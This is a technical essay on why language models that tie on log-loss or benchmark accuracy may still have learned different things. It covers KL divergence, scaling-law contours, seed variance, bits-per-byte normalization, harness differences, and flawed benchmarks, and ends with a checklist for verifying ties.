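# What Log-Loss and Benchmark Scores Leave Out About What Language Models Learn

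## What the two measures record, and how different models come to tie

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. Developers then rate the model mostly by its log-loss, which measures how well it predicts text, and its benchmark accuracy, which measures the share of questions it answers correctly. Two models can tie on both measures even when one has several times as many parameters and the other was trained on several times as much text. Because both measures are averages, a tie doesn't show that the models have learned the same things.

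### Log-loss and perplexity

The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log-loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average of these values over a text. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on mats", each word is one token, and two models, X and Y, predict the last three words.

| Next token | Probability from X | Loss of X | Probability from Y | Loss of Y |
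|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| mats | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| Average | | 1.461 | | 1.461 |

The tie is exact because a sum of logarithms depends only on the product of the probabilities, which is 0.0125 for both models. Yet Y gives "on" a much higher probability than X does, and X gives "mats" twice the probability that Y does.

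Log-loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, as here, and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. A log-loss of 1.461 nats equals 2.107 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss, here 4.31, and is the same in either base. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a perplexity of V. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns against taking the popular description of perplexity as the "effective number of choices" too literally, because a perplexity of 4 does not mean that there are four equally likely candidates at every position.

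Developers compute log-loss on a validation set, text held out of training, because the loss on training text can keep falling while the model merely memorizes it. Two models' losses are directly comparable only if both models split the text into the same tokens. Otherwise, developers have to convert the losses to bits per byte.

### Benchmark accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. MMLU consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported that their model Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU. Gopher, which has four times as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text, scored 60.0%. The results varied a good deal by subject, which the averages don't show. Chinchilla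 did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

Accuracy also ignores how sure the model was, whereas log-loss depends on it heavily. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out the relation for a yes-or-no task on which a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, its log-loss is

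−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right half the time, at 60% confidence, has a log-loss of 0.714, the same as a model that is right 72.3% of the time at 90% confidence. If the more confident model were right only 70% of the time, its log-loss would be worse than the other model's, at 0.765, even though its accuracy would be twenty points higher.

The same paper proves a result about long texts. It applies to a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, that uses the kind of position encoding found in most current designs and always outputs its most probable token. If the model copies every beginning of some endless string of bits correctly and with near-certainty, then for every sufficiently great length there is another string that it copies wrongly, although its average loss on that string is also close to zero. The average stays low because a single wrong token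 among thousands hardly changes it. Veličković and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows grew, the log-losses on the two converged, with some noise, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed.

### Log-loss as entropy plus distance from the truth

Some of the loss is nobody's fault. After "The cat sat on the" several words are possible, and even a perfect predictor could not know which one a writer chose. To separate this part from the model's own error, treat text as the output of a source that has definite probabilities. Write p(w | c) for the true probability that token w follows context c, and q(w | c) for the probability that the model gives. The expected loss in that context is −Σ p log q, with the sum running over all tokens w. Subtracting and adding Σ p log p gives

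−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q).

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The term Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the truth to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. Averaging over contexts, with each context counting in proportion to its frequency, yields

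log-loss = entropy of the text + average KL divergence from the truth to the model.

*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) interprets these quantities in terms of data compression. Log-loss in base 2 is the number of bits needed to encode the text with the model's probabilities, entropy is the smallest number possible, and the divergence is the number of bits wasted.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes explicit that the entropy is a property of the data, not the model. So if two models have the same log-loss on the same text, their average divergences from the truth are equal, but this doesn't determine how much the models differ from each other. Suppose half of all contexts are French and half are computer code, and in each context the likelier of two tokens has a true probability of 0.9. Model X gives that token 0.9 in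 French and 0.6 in code, while model Y gives it 0.6 in French and 0.9 in code. X's divergence is zero in French and 0.226 nats in code, and Y's is the reverse. Both models therefore have an average divergence of 0.113 nats and a log-loss of 0.438 nats.

Log-loss weights each kind of context by how often it occurs, so rare kinds barely affect it. If one kind accounts for one token in a million, a five-nat difference in average loss on those tokens changes the overall log-loss by 0.000005 nats.

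Equal loss does force agreement in the limit. Two models whose loss equals the entropy must both match the true distribution, and hence each other, in every context that occurs. For models whose loss is only close to the entropy, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, bounds how much they can differ. If each has an average divergence of δ nats from the true distribution, the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens differ by at most √(2δ) on average over contexts. This bound is ten percentage points at δ = 0.005. Once δ reaches 0.5, it is 100 percentage points or more, so it rules nothing out.

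Nobody can measure δ directly on a validation set, though. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves the same split for a fixed test text, using counted frequencies in place of true probabilities. In that version, the entropy term matters only for very short contexts. Longer contexts nearly always occur just once, so each has a single observed continuation and a counted entropy of zero. The entropy of the source that produced the text has to be estimated, and the estimates are unreliable.

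### Two levels of strategy

A strategy is the way a model gets from input to output, such as recalling a stored answer, applying a surface cue, or carrying out a general procedure. One can describe a strategy by the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs on new inputs, or by the internal computation that produces them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, draw the same distinction between what strategy a model follows and how it implements that strategy.

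In one experiment, researchers trained Transformers to predict draws from urns of coloured balls, each urn with its own mix, and compared the outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor treats the urn as one of the training urns and gives more weight to those that better fit the draws so far. The generalizing predictor allows any mix and predicts from the number of balls of each colour drawn so far, after adding one to each count.

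A small version with two training urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, shows how hard the two predictors can be to tell apart. Before any draw, both give red a probability of 50%. After one red ball, the memorizing predictor gives 68% and the generalizing predictor 67%. They differ clearly only after an unusual sequence, such as ten red balls in a row, when the memorizing predictor gives 80% and the generalizing predictor 92%. Wurgaft and colleagues used only a trained Transformer's outputs to establish which predictor it resembled, and the answer changed with the number of training urns and the length of training.

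In the urn case the predictions were only close, but Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used a grammar task on which two procedures agree completely on all the ordinary test items. Small Transformers had to turn statements into questions. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. A hierarchical rule, the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

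The training questions and the ordinary test contained only ambiguous sentences. The researchers trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several data mixtures. The seed fixes a run's starting weights and data order. Accuracy on the ordinary test was 100%, and training loss was consistent across seeds. On sentences that separate the rules, accuracy swung back and forth throughout training in some runs, and the runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%. With certain mixtures both outcomes occurred, so the seed alone determined which rule a model learned. These are toy models with a vocabulary of 72 words, but they show that two models can tie on loss and ordinary test accuracy while differing on every sentence that separates the rules.

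D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They found that such predictors behaved differently after deployment in fields from medical imaging to language processing.

Behaviour can also fail to show how a program works internally. One program adds two-digit numbers by carrying digits, while another looks up each pair in a table of all 8,100 answers. They give the same answer for every pair of two-digit numbers, but testing them on three-digit numbers or reading their code would tell them apart.

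### The scaling law and its contours

The grammar models tied at equal size and with equal data. For models of different size, ties follow from a regularity in how loss depends on scale. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters stand for positive constants estimated from the runs. Their derivation compares the best possible predictor of the text, the best Transformer with N parameters, and the Transformer that one actually gets from a single pass over D tokens. E is the loss of the best possible predictor, in other words the entropy. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best Transformer of size N, the price of a model that is too small. B/D^β is the further loss from stopping after D tokens, the price of too little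 training text. A small size term can therefore make up for a large data term and the reverse, and every value of L above E has a whole contour of pairs (N, D) that reach it.

If E is the entropy, the other two terms together are the average KL divergence. But E may not be the entropy, because it is a fitted constant whose value depends on the shape of the curve chosen for the fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted both this formula and an alternative, the Farseer law, to models of program code. The irreducible loss was substantial under the usual formula and near zero under the Farseer law.

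Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula also assumes training never repeats a token. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the formula for training without repeated tokens, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and text from the open Dolma-3 corpus. For one epoch (a single pass over the text), they obtained E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. With these values, doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by 0.82, and doubling the text multiplies the data term by 0.74.

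For a model with 600 million parameters, N^α is about 305, so the size term is 205/305, or 0.67. For 6 billion tokens, D^β is about 17,900, so the data term is 16,597/17,900, or 0.93. With E the total is 2.95. Two smaller models reach the same figure with more text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 10 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 2.95 |
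| 300 million | 8.9 billion | 30 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 2.95 |
| 100 million | 27 billion | 270 | 1.12 | 0.48 | 2.95 |

Assuming the fit uses the natural logarithm, as training code normally does, the loss is in nats per token and the perplexity is about 19. All three models have a loss 1.60 nats above E. Most of that gap comes from limited data for the 600-million model, while 70% of it comes from limited size for the 100-million model. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the 300-million and 100-million models take about the same compute to train, since the size that needs the least compute to reach this loss lies between them.

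More text can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. At 30 million parameters, the size term alone is 1.57, and a model would need some 18 trillion tokens to reach the target, about three thousand times what the 600-million model needed. Below roughly 28 million parameters, the size term exceeds 1.60, and no amount of text is enough to reach it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) call a larger model's advantage learnable via data scaling if a smaller model could catch up with enough text, and learnable via model scaling if the smaller model would stay behind even with infinite text. They add that power laws need not hold all the way to infinity, so the figure of 28 million is an extrapolation.

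The other figures in the example are also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals of the fit run from 1.0 to 1.6 for E, from 90 to 676 for A, from 7,677 to 34,475 for B, from 0.22 to 0.37 for α and from 0.40 to 0.47 for β. Even the interval for β looks too narrow, because Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis got a β of 0.298 when they kept every run and 0.482 when they dropped the 30 worst-fitting ones. The typical error of the one-epoch fit is about 0.13 nats at this loss, so three real models built to these specifications could easily fail to tie. The 300-million-parameter model is interpolated between sizes the researchers trained, and 270 tokens per parameter is well beyond the roughly 160 they report for models of 60 million parameters or more.

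Other papers report similar problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-examined the original 2022 fit and judged its confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that scaling-law fits can also tie. On four published sets of training runs, they searched for constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's. When they extended the matching curves far beyond the data, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

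The larger of two tied models still has the smaller size term and the larger data term, whatever the constants, as long as α and β are positive. How much the terms differ depends on the constants.

The size terms of the 600-million and the 300-million model differ by 0.15 nats, but the formula can't show whether that difference lies in rare facts, in long-range structure, or in small amounts across all text. Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much two models can disagree once the shortfall reaches half a nat. A shortfall of 1.60 nats is far above that, so the two models could in principle disagree almost everywhere. In practice they may well not, since Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis found that benchmark results followed validation loss along a single curve, regardless of the model's size or how they had stretched its training text.

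## Checking that two models really tie

Before comparing what two tied models have learned, researchers need to check that the models really tie. Published figures rarely show this. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, so two reported losses can match even when one model predicts the text better. Developers also usually train each model only once, so a difference between reported losses may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

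### The same text, in the same units

Both models have to predict exactly the same text, not just texts with the same meaning. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, give a hypothetical example. One model has a perplexity of 20 on the Spanish sentence "Sabe jugar al ajedrez". Another has a perplexity of 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are valid translations, so either model can come out ahead, depending on which translation the test set contains.

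Even on a single text, tokenizers get in the way. A tokenizer that cuts the text into more pieces gives the model more predictions to make, and they are easier on average, so the loss per token falls. Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (nats per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

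The correction can reverse a ranking. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Taylor and McCoy measured the perplexity of models from several families on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Two of the models, Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral and Gemma 3 27B from Google, change places:

| Model | Perplexity | Nats per token | Tokens | Total loss in nats | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.104 | 1.412 | 328,704 | 464,100 | 0.515 |
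| Gemma 3 27B | 4.740 | 1.556 | 294,912 | 458,900 | 0.509 |

The last column assumes a text of 1.3 million bytes, and any other length would scale both figures equally. Mixtral's loss is 9% lower per token, but its tokenizer produces 11% more tokens, so Gemma's total loss is about 1% lower. If the two models had tied per token, Gemma's total loss would have been 10% lower. Taylor and McCoy divide by the token count of a reference tokenizer, Llama 3's, instead of by bytes. The order is the same, with normalized perplexities of 4.99 for Mixtral and 4.90 for Gemma.

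A smaller problem is that test code often caps each passage at a fixed number of tokens, which ends the passage at a different place for each tokenizer. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) ran models on up to 1,024 tokens from each of 96 passages. This covered 432,878 bytes for Pythia, an open family of models from the research group EleutherAI, and 429,055 bytes for Alibaba's Qwen models. The difference is under 1%, but so was the gap between some models that people call tied. It is safer to end each passage at the same byte for every model.

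### Finished training runs

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards zero over the course of a run, which reduces the loss because smaller steps let the parameters settle. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through the run, before the learning rate has finished falling. A Pythia checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore differs from the model EleutherAI would have got by planning a run on half as much text.

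For this reason, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues judged that they could not reliably measure the effect of training length on the public families they studied, so they trained their own small models. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. At each amount of text they wanted to measure, they copied the model, lowered the copy's learning rate until its schedule ended, and then resumed the original run at the constant rate. Each copy is a finished model for its amount of text. Only the decay, which is the last 20% of each copy's training, is run separately, and this takes far less compute than starting a new run for every point.

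### How much the seed matters

Two training runs of the same recipe don't end at exactly the same loss, so a small gap between two models may mean nothing, and a gap of zero may be luck. To see how much the random seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) added nine runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for fifty runs in all. Every run used the same settings and the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, the Pile. Only the starting weights and the composition of the training batches changed.

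Final accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. To look for exceptions, van der Wal and colleagues took the four benchmarks on which all model sizes beat random guessing, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. They flagged only two runs, both of which had 410 million parameters and a spike in training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the models' predictions by KL divergence, and the same two runs are outliers among the seeds there too.

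The runs' individual answers were much less consistent than their accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of the questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. So two runs of one recipe can have about the same accuracy but give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

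Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of these runs on web text from August 2026. They excluded any run whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte, or 0.014 bits, above the median. The figures below are converted to bits per byte:

| Parameters | Runs kept | Mean loss | Drop in loss from pooling the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 6 | 1.320 | 0.057 |
| 31 million | 9 | 1.188 | 0.056 |
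| 70 million | 10 | 1.089 | 0.055 |
| 160 million | 9 | 0.949 | 0.044 |
| 410 million | 8 | 0.848 | 0.038 |

If they started from all ten runs at each size, the rule removed eight of the fifty runs, including four of the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues' test on accuracy had flagged none of those four, so the loss can vary noticeably between seeds even where benchmark scores look normal. The cut-off of 0.014 bits is between a tenth and a seventh of the difference in loss between one size and the next. Based on interpolation between the two largest sizes, a model would need about 14% more parameters to improve by that much, so anyone who compares single runs could easily mistake a model with an unlucky seed for a somewhat smaller one.

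The last column shows how much the runs disagree. Pooling the runs means averaging their log-probabilities for each possible next token and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The pooled prediction has a lower loss than the runs have on average, and the drop equals the average KL divergence from the pool to the runs. At 410 million parameters, the drop is 0.038 bits per byte, or roughly 0.12 nats per token. That is well over twice the cut-off for excluding a run, although the eight models differ only in their seed. Two tied models of different size will disagree by at least roughly this much anyway, so only disagreement beyond it should be attributed to size.

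Experiments at other scales give a rough idea of the noise in the loss. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0033 nats across five runs of a model with 5.5 million parameters, but only the starting weights varied, not the data order. *SPICE* (2026) cites an experiment with models of 134 million parameters in which the standard deviation over four seeds was at most 0.011. If it were 0.011, the difference between two runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 0.016, and a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance.

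Sometimes a training run fails. For *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight seeds of an ordinary recipe produced five models with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and three with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The researchers separated the failures by perplexity alone before computing the quantities they wanted to study. That order matters because someone who has already seen the results can easily find a reason to drop an inconvenient seed.

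Benchmark scores are noisy too, and scores on single benchmarks are noisier than averages. The five good models in *Through the Looking Glass* scored between 24.8% and 27.4% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 across benchmarks, while their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, spanned 1.6 points.

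Repeating a training run is expensive, and most researchers don't do it. *SPICE* uses one seed per configuration because of cost, and rounds its losses to two decimal places. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of models the size of its own (360 million to 3.1 billion parameters) rarely use independent seeds. Using three seeds in most settings, it rules out an improvement in loss from one variant of its method of more than 0.0046 at the smallest size and 0.0025 at the largest. Such a bound is more useful than saying that two losses are "the same", because it gives the largest difference the data still allow.

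Someone who has only one run of each model can use its final checkpoints to estimate the noise in benchmark scores without training more models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models of about a billion parameters with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. Heineman and colleagues found that five checkpoints give a rough estimate of this noise and about 20 give a good one on most benchmarks.

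### Isoplots

Two finished models rarely have exactly the same loss, but researchers can use an isoplot to compare their training runs at equal loss. They measure the validation loss and task score of checkpoints from each run, then plot score against loss to get one curve per run. A vertical line at any loss that both runs reached crosses each curve at that run's score.

Suppose model X scores 40% at a loss of 3.00 and 44% at 2.90, while model Y finishes at a loss of 2.95 with a score of 45%. Interpolation gives X a score of 42% at 2.95, so Y scores three points higher than X would at the same loss. If the curves coincide instead, loss alone is enough to predict the score, at least for these two models. Researchers have used isoplots this way for looped models, which apply the same block of layers several times.

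Unfinished learning-rate schedules can distort this comparison. If X is the larger model, it may reach a loss of 2.95 halfway through its run, when the learning rate is still high, while Y reaches it only at the end. X's checkpoint then has some extra loss that the rest of the schedule would have removed, and it has seen more text than a finished model of its size would need to reach 2.95. The high learning rate may not hurt the task score in proportion to the loss, so the schedule could cause some or all of the gap between the curves, in either direction. The fix is to decay the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did, because two runs with the same schedule still reach a given loss at different points in it.

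An isoplot with thirty points from one run also uses only one seed. The points share most of their training history, so a smooth curve is no evidence that a second run would produce the same curve.

### A tie on one text may not hold on another

A log-loss is measured on a particular validation set, so two models could tie on web pages and differ on program code, like the French and code models in the earlier example. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that how often this happens depends mostly on the models' training data.

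They plotted models' loss on one text against their loss on another, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For a given training recipe, the points lie close to a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models with this training data can reach on them, and K and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time. If the new models fell on the old curve, the change had no effect on the relation between the two losses, even if it made the models better or worse overall.

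Changing the training data moved the curve most, though removing duplicate documents from the Pile left it unchanged. The tokenizer had a moderate effect. Even two nearly identical versions of the GPT-2 tokenizer gave different curves, apparently because they handle the special tokens at the beginning and end of a text differently. Architecture had little effect, even though the comparison included Mamba, which works quite differently from a Transformer. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had a negligible effect.

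If two models have the same training data and tokenizer and lie on one curve relating loss on x to loss on y, a tie on x implies a tie on y, whatever their sizes. Models trained on different data lie on different curves. Suppose the loss on y is always 0.1 nats above the loss on x for one model's recipe and 0.3 nats above it for the other's. If the models tie at 3.0 on x, their losses on y are 3.1 and 3.3, so the first model would clearly win if y were the validation set.

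I would not read "negligible" as zero, though.

The plots span more than a nat of loss, so a difference of a few hundredths of a nat would be hard to see, even though it is several times the noise between seeds. The validation sets are also broad collections of mostly web text, so two models that tie on all of them could still differ in loss on a text chosen to exercise one particular skill.

### When benchmark scores tie for the wrong reason

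Benchmark ties need their own checks, starting with whether the benchmark can show a difference between the models. On four of the eight benchmarks that Van der Wal and colleagues used, every model did about as well as random guessing, so a model with 14 million parameters tied with one that has 29 times as many.

The answer format can cause the same problem. An evaluator can ask a model for the letter of the right option or compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. Heineman and colleagues used both formats, because models of up to a billion parameters score at chance when they have to pick a letter. Two small models might therefore tie in the letter format but differ in the other.

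Strong models' scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark's scale. Heineman and colleagues quantify this by dividing a benchmark's signal by its noise. The signal is the largest difference between the scores of any two models trained with similar compute, and the noise is the standard deviation over the last checkpoints of one run, both relative to the average score. For SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the ratio is 8.7 among models trained with about as much compute as a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but only 1.95 at the compute of the 32-billion-parameter version. At that larger scale, the best and worst models are only about two standard deviations apart, so nearly any pair will appear to tie. For a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the ratio rises from 0.9 at the smallest scale to 4.3 at the largest, because the small models could solve hardly any. Scoring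 models by their loss on the correct answer instead of by accuracy often improves the ratio and can break a tie without new questions.

Models that work through a task in many steps also depend on a harness, the software that passes them inputs, carries out their actions and manages their record of what has happened so far. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

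That is a gap of 37 points with no change to the model. If a rival matched Astra's Standard score of 62.7% using a harness built for it, we would learn almost nothing about the two models from the tie. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like one. A shared harness is the right default, but it can suit one model better than another, so it is worth checking whether the models still tie under a different harness.

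The questions themselves may be at fault. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and evaluators test a model's code to decide whether it has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026; The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 82 of these problems (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

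Together, these faults can give two models the same score even when one is the better programmer. The better model may fail a flawed test because its solution is correct but unexpected, while the other passes because it has memorized the published solution. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

### A checklist

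1. Score the same bytes with both models and compare bits per byte.
2. Use finished runs, or give each intermediate checkpoint its own learning-rate decay.
3. Train several seeds of each model, set the rule for excluding failed runs in advance, and report the largest gap the data still allow.
4. Repeat the comparison on other validation sets, especially if the training data or tokenizers differ.
5. Use the same prompts, answer format and harness for every benchmark, then see whether the tie survives a different harness.
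6. Look for test items in the training data, and inspect the items that both models fail.
7. Set aside benchmarks on which both models score near chance or near the ceiling, and make sure the rest have enough questions to detect a difference that matters.

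## Models of different size and training data at equal loss

Suppose two models pass these checks, one with more parameters and the other trained on more text, and their losses differ by no more than the variation between random seeds. Some experiments suggest that the two will do equally well on almost any benchmark. Others suggest that the larger one will store more facts, adapt better to new tasks, or have skills that the smaller one lacks. Both sets of results can be right, because the experiments measure different things and the effect of size on common skills is probably small.

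### The case that loss is enough

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each, and a 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion. All three had nearly the same architecture, the same tokenizer and the same mix of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 tasks, six in each language, ranging from trivia questions to mathematics word problems.

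They then plotted the score on each task against the loss, and the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve. When they plotted scores against training compute instead, the sizes fell on separate curves on most tasks. They used training loss rather than validation loss, but this matters little because 93% of the documents appeared only once in training.

Du and colleagues summarized each plot with two correlation coefficients. Spearman's is −1 if the score always rises when the loss falls, and Pearson's is −1 if it does so in a straight line. These are the results for seven of the tasks:

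| Task | What it tests | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions answered from memory | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | −0.831 | −0.884 |
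| MMLU | English exam questions | −0.804 | −0.903 |

Noise at high losses weakens the correlations for the exam questions, so their weakness doesn't mean that size matters more there. On both exam benchmarks and on the mathematics problems in both languages, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, so the order of their scores above that loss is mostly noise. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability of the right answer instead of by accuracy. Two models that tie at a loss of 2.3 on this corpus would therefore also tie on MMLU, at about 25%, even if they had learned different things.

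Most of these checkpoints come from the middle of a run, when the learning rate was still high. To avoid this, Du and colleagues trained 28 more models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The finished models again fell largely on one curve per task. But none of them did much better than guessing on the exam questions or the mathematics problems, so this cleaner test covers only eight of the 12 tasks.

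Models from other developers gave similar results. On each of six tasks, Pythia checkpoints of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss. For Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, Du and colleagues had to read the losses and scores off published graphs. Most points followed one trend, but over the first 10% of its training tokens, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing in the original graphs may have caused this difference.

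Qin and colleagues extended the test to models trained on the same text more than once. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters either on several passes over a corpus or on a mixture of the corpus and paraphrases of it written by another language model. With repetition, two models of the same size can reach the same loss after training on different amounts of distinct text. According to their fit, a 100-million-parameter model trained for five passes over 2 billion tokens ends at about the same loss as one trained for a single pass over 8 billion different tokens. The second model might be able to recall more facts, since it was trained on four times as much distinct text.

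Yet the single curve mentioned earlier, relating benchmark results to validation loss, held for each task separately, with both repeated and paraphrased text. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on five tasks, including HellaSwag and RACE. For tasks these small models can hardly do, such as TriviaQA and GSM8K, they measured how many bits per byte the model needed to predict the correct answer. They concluded that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability. Taken literally, this means that once you know a model's loss, knowing its size or training data would not improve your prediction of its score.

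### What a pooled correlation can hide

The plots don't support a claim that strong. A high correlation across all the models shows that loss explains most of the variation in scores, but size could still have a small effect.

Suppose two models' scores each rise linearly by 40 points as their losses fall over the same range, and the larger model scores 2.5 points higher at every loss. Pooling evenly spaced checkpoints from both models gives a Pearson correlation between loss and score of −0.994, the figure Du and colleagues reported for TriviaQA. Many published improvements on benchmarks are smaller than 2.5 points. In the real data, noise and curvature account for some of the shortfall from −1, so the effect of size may well be smaller, but the correlation doesn't rule out a 2.5-point gap.

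The effect is even harder to see when the models cover different ranges of loss. If most of the points at high loss come from the small model and most at low loss come from the large one, the large model's advantage just makes the shared curve look steeper.

This problem affects Qin and colleagues' data too. Under their scaling law, a model with 14 million parameters can't get below a loss of about 3.30, however much text it is trained on. A 600-million-parameter model passes that loss after about 2.9 billion tokens, or five tokens per parameter. The two models can therefore have equal loss only while the larger one has been trained on very little text for its size.

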